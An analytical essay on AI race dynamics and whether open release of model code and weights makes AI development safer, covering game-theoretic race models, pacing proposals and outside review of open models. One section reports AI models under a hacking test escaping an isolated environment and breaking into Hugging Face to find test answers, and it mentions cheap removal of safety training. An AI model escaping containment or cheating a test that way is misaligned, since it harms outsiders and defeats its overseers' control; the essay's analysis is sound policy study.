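Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the temptation to skip safety work into a small mathematical model. It works like this:

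- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *x*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *m*.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *x* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 they don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

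A team gains one point by dropping every precaution. The range *m* therefore measures how much skill matters compared with dropping precautions. If *m* is 2, a team at the bottom of the range cannot catch one at the top even by dropping them all.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium under each of three states of knowledge. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

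**Nobody knows any capability, including their own.** The teams are all in the same position, so they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/*m*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, which equals *es*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

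ε*es*/*m* = ε/*n*, so *s* = *m*/(*en*).

The risk of disaster is 1 − *m*/(*en*), or zero if *m* is at least *en*.

**Each team knows only its own capability.** A capable team is likely to win, so it gives up less by being careful. The same balancing of gain and loss gives

*s* = *x*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

The most capable team always wins, and its capability averages *mn*/(*n* + 1). As long as *m* is no larger than *e*(*n* − 1) + 1, the risk is

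1 − *mn*/[(*n* + 1)(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1)].

**Everyone knows every capability.** The leader now has to worry only about the second team, which is behind by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win by dropping its own safety just below *s* − Δ. That is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Cutting corners therefore pays only if *s* is above Δ/*e*. The leader chooses exactly Δ/*e*, or 1 if the gap is large enough for complete safety. The gap averages *m*/(*n* + 1), so for *m* no larger than *e* the risk is

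1 − *m*/(*e*(*n* + 1)).

For larger *m*, the risk has an additional term, (*m* − *e*)^(*n*+1)/[*e*(*n* + 1)*m*^*n*], because a bigger gap cannot make a completely safe leader any safer.

With enmity at its maximum of 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and range | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *m* = 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
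| 2 teams, *m* = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 teams, *m* = 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 teams, *m* = 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The 0.83 figure depends on assuming that an AI built without precautions always causes a disaster, and that each team can trade safety for speed at the same fixed rate, so it should not be treated as a forecast. The direction of the changes is more useful. Risk rises when more teams join or when skill matters less, and it falls when enmity falls. For example, halving the enmity reduces the risk in the first row from 0.42 to 0.23.

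### What publishing code changes in the model

Armstrong and colleagues' model has no variable for openness, so applying it to a release requires interpretation. The natural reading is that publishing code increases *n*, because more groups can compete, and reduces *m*, because it narrows the differences between groups.

Suppose a release raises the capability of the weakest possible team from 0 to 1 and leaves the strongest at 2. Only differences between scores decide who wins, so a race with capabilities from 1 to 2 is the same as one with capabilities from 0 to 1. The release has in effect lowered *m* from 2 to 1.

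With two teams, *m* = 2 and all capabilities known, the risk is 0.42. Adding three teams raises it to 0.67, and so does halving the range. Doing both raises it to 0.83.

However, a release may not cause either change. Most people who download code can't pay for a frontier training run, so *n* increases only if a release brings in groups that already have a data centre or can get one. The range could widen if Karpathy was right that Google would gain most from OpenAI's publications, because the strongest team would move further ahead. In the model, that makes the race safer, provided that the strongest team uses its lead for safety.

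Adding teams can even reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take large risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With *e* = 0.5 and a wide range of *m* = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. But a release that added teams would probably also narrow the range, and extra teams raise the risk when the range is narrow.

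A newer model supports the usual finding that more competitors make a race more dangerous, but for a different reason. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total, the industry as a whole puts more into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster once someone builds it. Past a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects that reaching AGI will leave it worse off. A release that lets five start-ups compete for the same engineers and chips looks much like adding firms in this model.

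A published recipe also saves every firm money, which is roughly like giving each one more resources. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more resources always bring AGI sooner, but they can make it more or less dangerous, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical point.

### Knowing what rivals can do

The best-known result in *Racing to the Precipice* is that more information makes the race more dangerous. "Information" here means knowledge of how capable the teams are. That knowledge doesn't help anyone build an AI, so the result is not a finding about open source.

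A company can publish its newest model's test scores but not its code, which shows rivals how far ahead it is but not how it got there. It can also publish a training library without revealing how good its unreleased models are. In the race model, publishing the scores would move the race to another column of the table, while publishing the library would move it down the rows. An open-weight release may do both, since rivals can build on the released system and measure exactly what it does. Bostrom made the same distinction in a note to his 2017 paper, citing the race model for the claim that transparency about capabilities would be expected to worsen the race even if it gave no help with design.

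More information also does not always increase risk in the model. Risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but a real company has a fair idea of its own strength. The practical comparison is therefore between teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With five teams and *m* = 1, the risk is the same in both cases at maximum enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 0.67 when teams know everyone's capability and 0.72 when they know only their own.

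Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made a more important correction. In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Real research involves luck, so they let the weaker side win sometimes. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*d*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

The number *d* measures how decisive the race is. (The paper calls it *m*, but it is unrelated to the range of capabilities.) At *d* = 1, a state that leads by half a point wins 62% of the time. At *d* = 6 it wins 95% of the time, and if *d* is infinite it always wins, as in the original model.

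Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than each state knowing only its own, but only when small leads decide the race. In the main example, with two states, enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, this happens when *d* is above 6. Below 6, states are safer if they know each other's capabilities.

States that learn they are far apart in the race compete less, because the weaker one sees little point in taking risks and the stronger one can be careful without much risk of losing. States that learn they are close may both cut corners on safety, but this is attractive only if a small gain in speed is likely to win the race. When luck matters more, the caution that comes from knowing the gap is large outweighs the corner-cutting that comes from knowing it is small.

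Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's output of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961, when it learned the estimates were wrong, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented that rush. Information had the opposite effect when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, also in 1957. The launch showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in a close race, and the United States, which had not made speed a priority, launched its own satellite four months later.

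These cases fit the theory, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it and give only one example for each combination of gap and information. The Sputnik case shows that the Americans hurried, which doesn't necessarily mean they gave up safety.

Published code could also affect the race by making it more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness, *d*, to be low while nobody knows which approach will work, and high when a new technology is a variation on an existing one. Published code presumably removes some of the doubt about what works. If so, it makes the race more decisive as well as closer, and in their model more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

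They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser runs dangerous tests during the race, its choices add to the total risk. Each side then benefits less from its own caution, and the risk rises in their simulations. This version is probably closer to a world with many capable open models, where a developer in fifth place can still cause an accident.

### Developers who have fallen behind

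The models so far mostly suggest that a narrow gap is dangerous, but this depends on how a developer behaves when it is far behind, and there is some disagreement about that. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding whether to use a technology before they know how to make it safe. In that model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile holds back unless it catches up with the leader, so helping it catch up creates the danger. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe work by Stafford and others in which a larger gap is riskier if the two sides are bitter enemies, because a state that expects to lose and cannot accept losing has little reason to be careful.

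In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to what the opponent had just done. A release that helped a trailing developer catch up might therefore make that developer more careful but the leader less careful. Playing such a game is very different from running a company, where a mistake could be fatal and hundreds of people influence the decision.

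### Whether open models reduce the incentive to race

None of these models explains why a developer would publish, or how its release affects other developers' profits. *How do open AI models affect incentive to race*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that open AI models may reduce racing because they make closed models less profitable.

If a customer values a closed model at $10 a day and the best free model at $6, the company selling the closed model can charge at most the $4 difference. If the free model improves until it is worth $8, the company can charge only $2, so training the closed model brings in less money.

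A better free model reduces the company's incentive to build its next model only if the free model is about to overtake the company's current one. Upgrading from a $10 model to a $13 one brings in an extra $3 a day whether the free model is worth $6 or $8. But if the free model will soon be worth $12, the old model will earn nothing and the new one will earn $1 a day, so upgrading brings in only $1 a day more.

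This is a reasonable account of a company that cares only about revenue. Commenters on the post replied that governments might care much more about being ahead. A government that had given up on catching up could try again once its researchers learn from a good open model. Others doubted that founders, who tend to be very confident, would slow down soon just because profits looked low. The post also leaves out how much work an open model saves people who train closed ones, which is the main subject of the argument about information hazards. Lower profits could also reduce a company's safety budget.

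Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, directly model the decision to publish. A team that publishes its work makes progress because outsiders fix bugs and good researchers want to join. Its competitors also make progress, because they can use what it published. Each team in the model wants to be as far ahead of its best competitor, or as little behind, as possible.

Suppose a team is at 60 points and the leader is at 100. If publishing gains the team 5 points and the leader 2, the gap shrinks from 40 to 37, so the team publishes. If the leader's closest rival is at 95, and publishing would gain the leader 5 points and the rival 8, the leader's lead would shrink from 5 to 2, so it keeps its work closed. Teams that are behind therefore have the most reason to open their models, which fits the open releases from Chinese companies.

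Other trailing teams might gain far more from the release than the leader does. In Mladenovic and colleagues' model, the publishing team ignores those gains unless one of these teams becomes its strongest competitor. Strategic releases would then tend to bring more developers close behind the leader, some of whom may be careless. However, this conclusion combines their model with the earlier ones. Mladenovic and colleagues include no variable for safety and treat all scientific progress as desirable.

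A release could also help careful developers more than careless ones. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares sophisticated adversaries, including well-funded competitors, with a scattered group of defenders. Adversaries can steal a model, distil it or use a similar one from abroad. In the paper's baseline, they take an average of 1.05 years to find an adequate substitute for a withheld model, and defenders take 1.43 years. On those assumptions, an immediate release raises the chance of having the capability after one year by 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders.

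Commey mainly discusses misuse, but the same calculation applies to developers. If careless developers are better at getting around restrictions, withholding a model mostly holds back careful ones. It is unclear whether careless developers are better at this, because the rates in the calculation are assumptions and many of the laboratories that take safety seriously are also rich and well staffed.

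### When firms can slow down and watch each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once, and the race ends when somebody wins. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that earn profits continuously and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no risk of disaster while the best AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, and the risk never falls as the AI gets further ahead of safety research.

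Suppose two firms' profits would each grow by 20% a year if they raced at full speed, and safety research moves half as fast as the firms can. If both slow down to match safety research, their profits grow by 10% a year. Racing forever is worse for both if it brings a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 10% a year.

Whether two competing AI firms slow down depends on the risk. They race when it is low, and only slowing down is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or slowing down can be stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes a slower pace easier to sustain but doesn't rule out racing, even if the research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

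The leader in this model moves ahead of safety research by a chosen distance, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. It can do this because losing the lead reduces its profit but doesn't prevent it from starting again later. Bostrom's leader can't pause in this way because the first superintelligent AI might settle the future for everyone. Much of the disagreement about pausing is therefore about whether AI development has a point after which developers who are behind can no longer catch up.

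Fudenberg and Koh also examine what happens if firms can hide their progress for a while, as AI companies do when they use a stronger model internally before selling it. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can react, which makes it more tempting to break an understanding to go slowly. Openness about capabilities makes pacing easier here because firms that interact repeatedly can use what they learn about each other to catch cheating. This differs from the 2013 result because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* make a single choice, so they can use knowledge about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up.

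The second situation seems more realistic for AI companies, at least until one of them is very close to a decisive lead. They can see most of what their rivals sell, but not what their rivals are testing. Reports on the abilities of unreleased models would reduce that uncertainty without giving anyone code or weights to build on.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter on automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They added that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately, so they wanted US support for developing them. The letter asks for the ability to slow development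 if that becomes necessary. It does not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

The letter's signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) also lists employees of Mistral AI, which releases open-weight models, and Hugging Face, which hosts them. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

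This is fairly good evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure that Bostrom and the race models describe. It is weaker evidence that the companies would accept a slowdown, because they give up little by supporting one until somebody proposes actual limits. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics expect that government intervention would mainly protect established firms and their profits.

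Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, apply the idea to two countries. They criticise the 2013 model for leaving out what motivates the players' investment decisions. In their own model, the choice depends on whether the benefit of being first outweighs the perceived risks of going faster. If the perceived risks are larger, countries may still race, but an agreement to slow down is more stable. Shared evidence of danger could therefore make such an agreement easier to keep.

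In September 2026 Amodei called for pacing frontier AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon expressed support. That month, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws urged the companies to work together, writing that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Open releases would affect how long any such slowdown could last. OpenAI also signed the open letter in favour of open weights, which Willison dates to 24 July, four days before "Pacing the Frontier". A company can consistently support both, for instance if it wants developers to release only models well behind the frontier. But if the leading companies stop and other developers do not, the others can keep building on the code and weights already published. They would probably advance more slowly than before,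 since the leaders would no longer produce new methods for them to copy. If they still closed a four-month gap in four months, they would catch up two months before the leaders finished the six months of safety work in Bostrom's example.

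## What outside reviewers can do with open code and weights

The six months of safety work in Bostrom's example might take less time if more people did it. Releasing the system lets researchers outside the company look for flaws and test fixes, and they may notice problems that its builders missed. A release could therefore make AI safer on balance, even though it also helps rivals catch up.

### Why safety might gain more than capability

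Bostrom himself had a doubt about this argument. Secrecy keeps outside experts from making a system more powerful as well as from making it safer, so opening it may simply speed up both kinds of work.

Even equal help can leave less time. Suppose safety research needs another 24 months, and in 30 months someone will build an AI that is dangerous without it. With these made-up figures, the effect of a release depends on which work outsiders speed up more:

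| Effect of outside help | Safety research done | Dangerous AI built | Months to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 30 months | 6 |
| Both 1.5 times as fast | 16 months | 20 months | 4 |
| Safety 2 times, capability 1.5 times | 12 months | 20 months | 8 |
| Safety 1.2 times, capability 1.5 times | 20 months | 20 months | 0 |

Bostrom gave two reasons to hope that safety gains more than ability does. One is that people can fool themselves about safety more easily than about ability. A team soon learns that its model can't program, because the model fails programming tests, but a model that will behave badly in some rare situation may pass every test its makers thought of. Wishful thinking and groupthink can therefore distort judgements about safety more easily, and outsiders may correct those judgements.

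University researchers and charities may also put a larger share of their effort into safety than a company would. The company keeps the profits from a more capable model, but safety research benefits everyone, and the company gets only a small part of that benefit.

Bostrom also saw reasons to expect that openness might help capability work more than safety work. Researchers already publish much of their safety work, so it has less to gain from further openness. Safety work may also be harder to divide among many scattered people. Volunteers may prefer to work on capability because it is more fun or shows off their skill better. And outsiders could dilute an exceptionally careful group's focus on safety, although Bostrom adds that most groups will think they are exceptional whether or not they are.

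Much of the best-known outside work on open models has focused on capabilities. Other groups reproduced R1's training method, and Cognition improved Kimi K3's programming ability. A small amount of safety research could still matter more than all of that, but there is little reason so far to assume that outsiders will mostly work on safety.

### The comparison with open-source software

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces a July 2026 open letter in favour of open weights, which had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. The letter argues that open-source software showed that transparency "can be more secure than obscurity", and that AI safety may likewise depend on letting more people test and strengthen models.

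With ordinary software, a stranger reads the source code, finds a mistake and tells the people who maintain the program. They correct a few lines, and users' computers download the new version. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined why disclosing a flaw so often helps defenders more than attackers, and whether the same would hold for AI research. Much of their answer depends on three conditions:

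- Whether a fix exists. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and it removes the flaw completely.
- How fast the fix spreads. A website's owner can correct it for every visitor at once, and many programs update themselves.
- Whether attackers would have found the flaw anyway. Software flaws are plentiful and usually easier to find than a new scientific result, so keeping quiet about one gives limited protection.

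By contrast, in 2003 a researcher published a weakness in master-key systems, in which one key opens every door in a building. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have required changing the locks building by building.

Shevlane and Dafoe think the weaknesses that AI misuse exploits are often like flaws in physical locks, which are harder to fix than flaws in software. For example, criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and a software patch can't change people's habit of recognising each other by voice. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than disclosing vulnerabilities does in computer security.

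Published defences can also help the people they are meant to stop. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that the articles Grover's detector let through were harder to detect. A careless developer could similarly train a model on published safety tests until it passed them, without making it safer.

Shevlane and Dafoe discuss accidents only in an appendix, but accidents are the main concern when a release helps other developers. With accidents, the defect is in the technology, so researchers can try to repair the model instead of changing how people behave. Disclosing the defect is also less risky, because a hurried developer who learns about it gains no new way to do harm and might become more careful. As far as accidents are concerned, news of a safety defect is nearly always worth publishing. The hazard comes from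 giving everyone the model so that reviewers can find the defect.

### What code reveals

Open-source review works because the code determines what a program does. A language model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, so a well-behaved model and a copy retrained to misbehave can run on the same code, and a reviewer could not tell them apart by reading it.

Reviewers can check the rules in an AI agent's harness, such as when the agent must ask permission, as they would check any other program. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* announced a group of companies that share open security tools, and argued that safety depends on harnesses, permissions and logs as well as models. One of the tools it describes is Safetensors, Hugging Face's format for storing weights, which prevents a downloaded file from secretly running code. Openness helps here for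 the same reasons as in other software, but a model stored in a safe format may still be unsafe.

To study the model itself, reviewers have to run it many times and compare its answers, or record what happens inside it as it works.

### A defect in DeepSeek's R1

The security company CrowdStrike used the first approach on DeepSeek's R1. It ran the published weights itself, so any filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes how the researchers added irrelevant details about the customer, such as its business or location, to 50 programming tasks. They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of these details, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another AI model graded the security of the code.

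When the prompt included no such details, R1 wrote code with security flaws 19% of the time. When the prompt described an industrial control system "based in Tibet", R1 wrote code with severe flaws 27.2% of the time. Mentions of Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, also politically sensitive in China, made the code significantly less secure too.

The Tibet figure comes from only 250 answers, and a rise that large could appear by chance in one or two of the 121 versions. The pattern across several sensitive subjects is more convincing. The grader's judgments matched a person's on about 91% of a sample of 85 answers, but its mistakes could explain the result only if they depended on the customer's politics.

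CrowdStrike's other finding depended more directly on having the weights. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, often after planning the whole answer in its reasoning. Since no outside filter was running, the refusals must have come from the weights. Someone testing R1 through DeepSeek's app could not have ruled out a filter as the cause.

The weights did not show why R1 behaved this way. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line might have taught it to associate these groups with bad things, which affected the code it wrote. Testing that idea properly would require the training data, which DeepSeek did not publish.

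### What the neurons in an open model do

Other researchers study the neurons inside a model, which are small units that each produce a number, and try to work out what makes that number large. Many had concluded that single neurons were too confusing to interpret, because some seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

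In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that this view was mostly wrong. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. He examined Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and split each neuron into two halves, one for its positive values and one for its negative values. In his preliminary estimate, about 90% of these halves had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had interpreted about 1.7% of the neurons in an earlier model, even by its most generous measure.

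Better tools account for part of the change. One neuron in the study responds to the Titanic, and often to signs that the next word will be "boat". An automated tool missed this second pattern because it examined only the preceding text, and it reported that the neuron also had unrelated functions. Cammarata also retrained the old image model with later improvements to its design. The share of neurons in its last layer that made sense rose from almost none to 99–100%.

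Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how weak a response one counts and how one defines a single job. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

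Hilton and Cammarata could both be right. A researcher could know each neuron's main function and still be far from understanding how billions of connections between neurons produce a plan or a lie. But if Cammarata's result holds up, a reviewer could look for the neurons that behave differently when a prompt to R1 mentions Tibet. A company could use the same method on a closed model, so outside work on open models may also make closed ones safer. It might also help developers make those models more capable, as Bostrom feared.

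### Whether a fix reaches the copies

CrowdStrike did not report a fix to R1, and there is no evidence here that one reached the copies people had already downloaded. CrowdStrike advised companies to test any programming assistant thoroughly in the setting where they planned to use it.

Even if DeepSeek published corrected weights, developers would not have to adopt them, as Tse and colleagues note, and many would already have altered their copies. Programmers can usually combine a software patch with their own earlier changes, but developers who switch to corrected weights will usually have to repeat their fine-tuning, so those in a hurry may well keep the old weights.

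Flaws also spread to new models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers who build on an open model inherit its weaknesses. CrowdStrike, for example, found much the same bias, often in a stronger form, in a smaller Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Correcting R1 would not fix the smaller model. Bostrom wrote in 2017 that open development could leave many AIs with the same control flaw because their makers had used the same code and algorithms.

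A company could add a filter around the model instead of changing its weights, but anyone who runs their own copy can remove the filter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this among the basic difficulties of open models, and also lists easier safety research among their benefits.

When someone finds a defect in a model with open weights, careful developers can immediately test their own copies and try to retrain them, while customers of a closed model have to wait for its owner to act.

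### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it had never planned to release. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability, with some of their usual safeguards off, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

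According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines and used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would normally have taken days. Running the model themselves also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive material inside the company.

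Supporters of open models saw the incident as strong evidence for their view. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". NVIDIA's alliance called the incident a reminder that defenders need powerful open systems they can run themselves. Hugging Face itself was more cautious and wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

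OpenAI concluded that safety and security must keep pace with what models can do, and promised stronger containment and monitoring. It also admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller use of its models. Amodei responded to the industry letter in Anthropic's statement on open weights later that month, but did not discuss the incident. He disputed the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

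Many of these positions suit the companies that hold them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that NVIDIA gains from every new model that needs chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models. OpenAI signed the letter despite its commercial interest in closed models.

The incident supports the fairly narrow claims that a closed laboratory can have a serious accident that affects outsiders, and that an open model can be useful to the victim. The second claim is about defending against an attack, not finding faults in the model that caused it. GLM-5.2 was useful partly because no provider could refuse the victim's request, and an attacker would value it for the same reason.

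OpenAI afterwards shut the prototype down, encrypted it and cut off its own researchers' access. This favours keeping weights closed, because OpenAI could have taken these steps only with its own copy if it had already published the weights.

The public also knew only what OpenAI chose to disclose. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were demanding more details, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was ongoing. OpenAI promised a technical report and asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings.

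### How much restricted access could provide

A company can let chosen reviewers study a model without giving them a copy. What they can learn depends on how much it lets them see, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) sets out:

| What reviewers get | What they can study |
|---|---|
| The model's answers | Its behaviour, with limited and noisy measurements |
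| Answers and their probabilities | Also how likely it was to give a different answer |
| Weights | All of its outputs, and many questions about its inner workings |
| Weights, training data and intermediate versions | Also how training produced a behaviour |

The work in the last row requires much of the full recipe. A reviewer who wants to know why R1 writes worse code for Tibet needs the training data and intermediate versions, and publishing these would also help a follower train its own model. A company that wants this review without helping rivals has a good reason to let reviewers work on the company's own machines.

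Researchers could have done much of the R1 study with restricted access. Any paying customer can send 30,250 prompts to a closed model, and a company could switch off its filters for testers it trusts. Restricted access also allows some tests that involve retraining. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of an open Llama 2 model for less than $200, and by Zhan and colleagues, who did something similar to a closed model through its owner's fine-tuning service, without having the weights.

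Cammarata's study would have been harder to do this way. He spent many months on it, compared several models and trained new versions of the old image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. A company could supply the internal measurements, but he would have needed permission from each of several companies for work with unpredictable results. An open release also lets in people no company would think to invite, and they can repeat an experiment years later, after the company has changed or withdrawn the model.

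Outside reviewers may also lack independence. A company that picks its reviewers can avoid the most critical ones or limit what they publish. METR and Redwood Research planned to disclose the terms of their work for OpenAI, which would at least let readers judge how free they had been. Developers who publish weights may not be candid either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that they currently have little incentive to be transparent about how they manage risks.

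Restricted access also can't replace what Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. Admission to OpenAI's programme might have prevented the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send its attack records outside the company, to OpenAI, whose own models had carried out the attack.

However, outsiders can review a model still in development only through restricted access. Open models usually trail the best closed ones by several months, so people who study open models may miss problems that appear first in stronger systems. OpenAI's prototype caused damage even though it was never released as a product, and outsiders could have found its faults in time only if OpenAI had given them access before the test.

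## Secrecy, distrust and concentrated power

A company that shows its model only to invited reviewers may satisfy them, but its rivals still have to guess what it is building and how it would use it. Some supporters of openness think this guessing is dangerous because rivals who fear the worst will hurry to build powerful AI of their own. They also object to leaving the technology with a few firms or governments, even careful ones.

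### How secrecy can start a race

The argument from distrust goes roughly like this:

1. A developer works on powerful AI in secret.
2. Its rivals can't tell whether the work is safe or whether the developer means well.
3. Trusting the wrong developer could be disastrous, so they plan for the worst.
4. They start projects of their own, or speed up the ones they have.
5. The secretive developer notices this and speeds up too, which leaves everyone less time for safety work.

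Rivals can have reason to build their own AI even if they think the worst outcome is unlikely. Suppose a rival sees a 20% chance that a secret project would use its AI to dominate everyone else. The rival counts that outcome as a loss of 100 and could prevent it by spending 10 on its own AI. Its expected loss is 20, which is more than 10, so it builds. If the secret project could convince the rival that the chance was only 5%, the expected loss would fall to 5 and the rival would not build.

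In an early online debate about secrecy in AI, one commenter argued that well-meaning developers should share their work so they can recognise each other. The commenter reasoned that sharing is a believable sign of good intentions because it requires a sacrifice, while a group that keeps secrets shows itself to be selfish and gets no help. Another replied that untrustworthy groups would take the published work and keep their own work secret. A third worried more about good people making mistakes than about bad people.

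Publishing signals trustworthiness only if an untrustworthy group would lose more by publishing than it would gain from being trusted. That is doubtful in AI, where publishing often benefits the publisher. Bostrom lists recruitment and prestige among the private benefits, and companies that have fallen behind can use a release to weaken the leader. Publishing also isn't evidence of competence, so it can't distinguish a careful group from a well-meaning one that is about to make a mistake.

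### The distrust behind OpenAI

On 25 May 2015, about six months before OpenAI launched, Altman emailed Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with the technology belonging to the world through a non-profit.

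In November 2015 Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, so that OpenAI would not sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook. On launch day Altman heard that Google's DeepMind was about to make huge counter-offers to OpenAI's recruits, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

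Distrust helped to create a second major laboratory, OpenAI, which later sped up the field. Cottier found that OpenAI's GPT-3 paper showed DeepMind and Google how useful large language models could be.

It is less clear that secrecy caused the distrust. Bostrom noted that Google's researchers regularly presented their latest work at conferences in those years, sometimes with the source code. Musk said years later that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, one of Google's founders, had not taken AI safety seriously enough in their late-night conversations. This is Musk's own account, and he had other motives, including a strong wish to be in charge. But if his account is right, he distrusted Google because of what he thought he knew about its goals, and publishing more code would have done little to reassure him.

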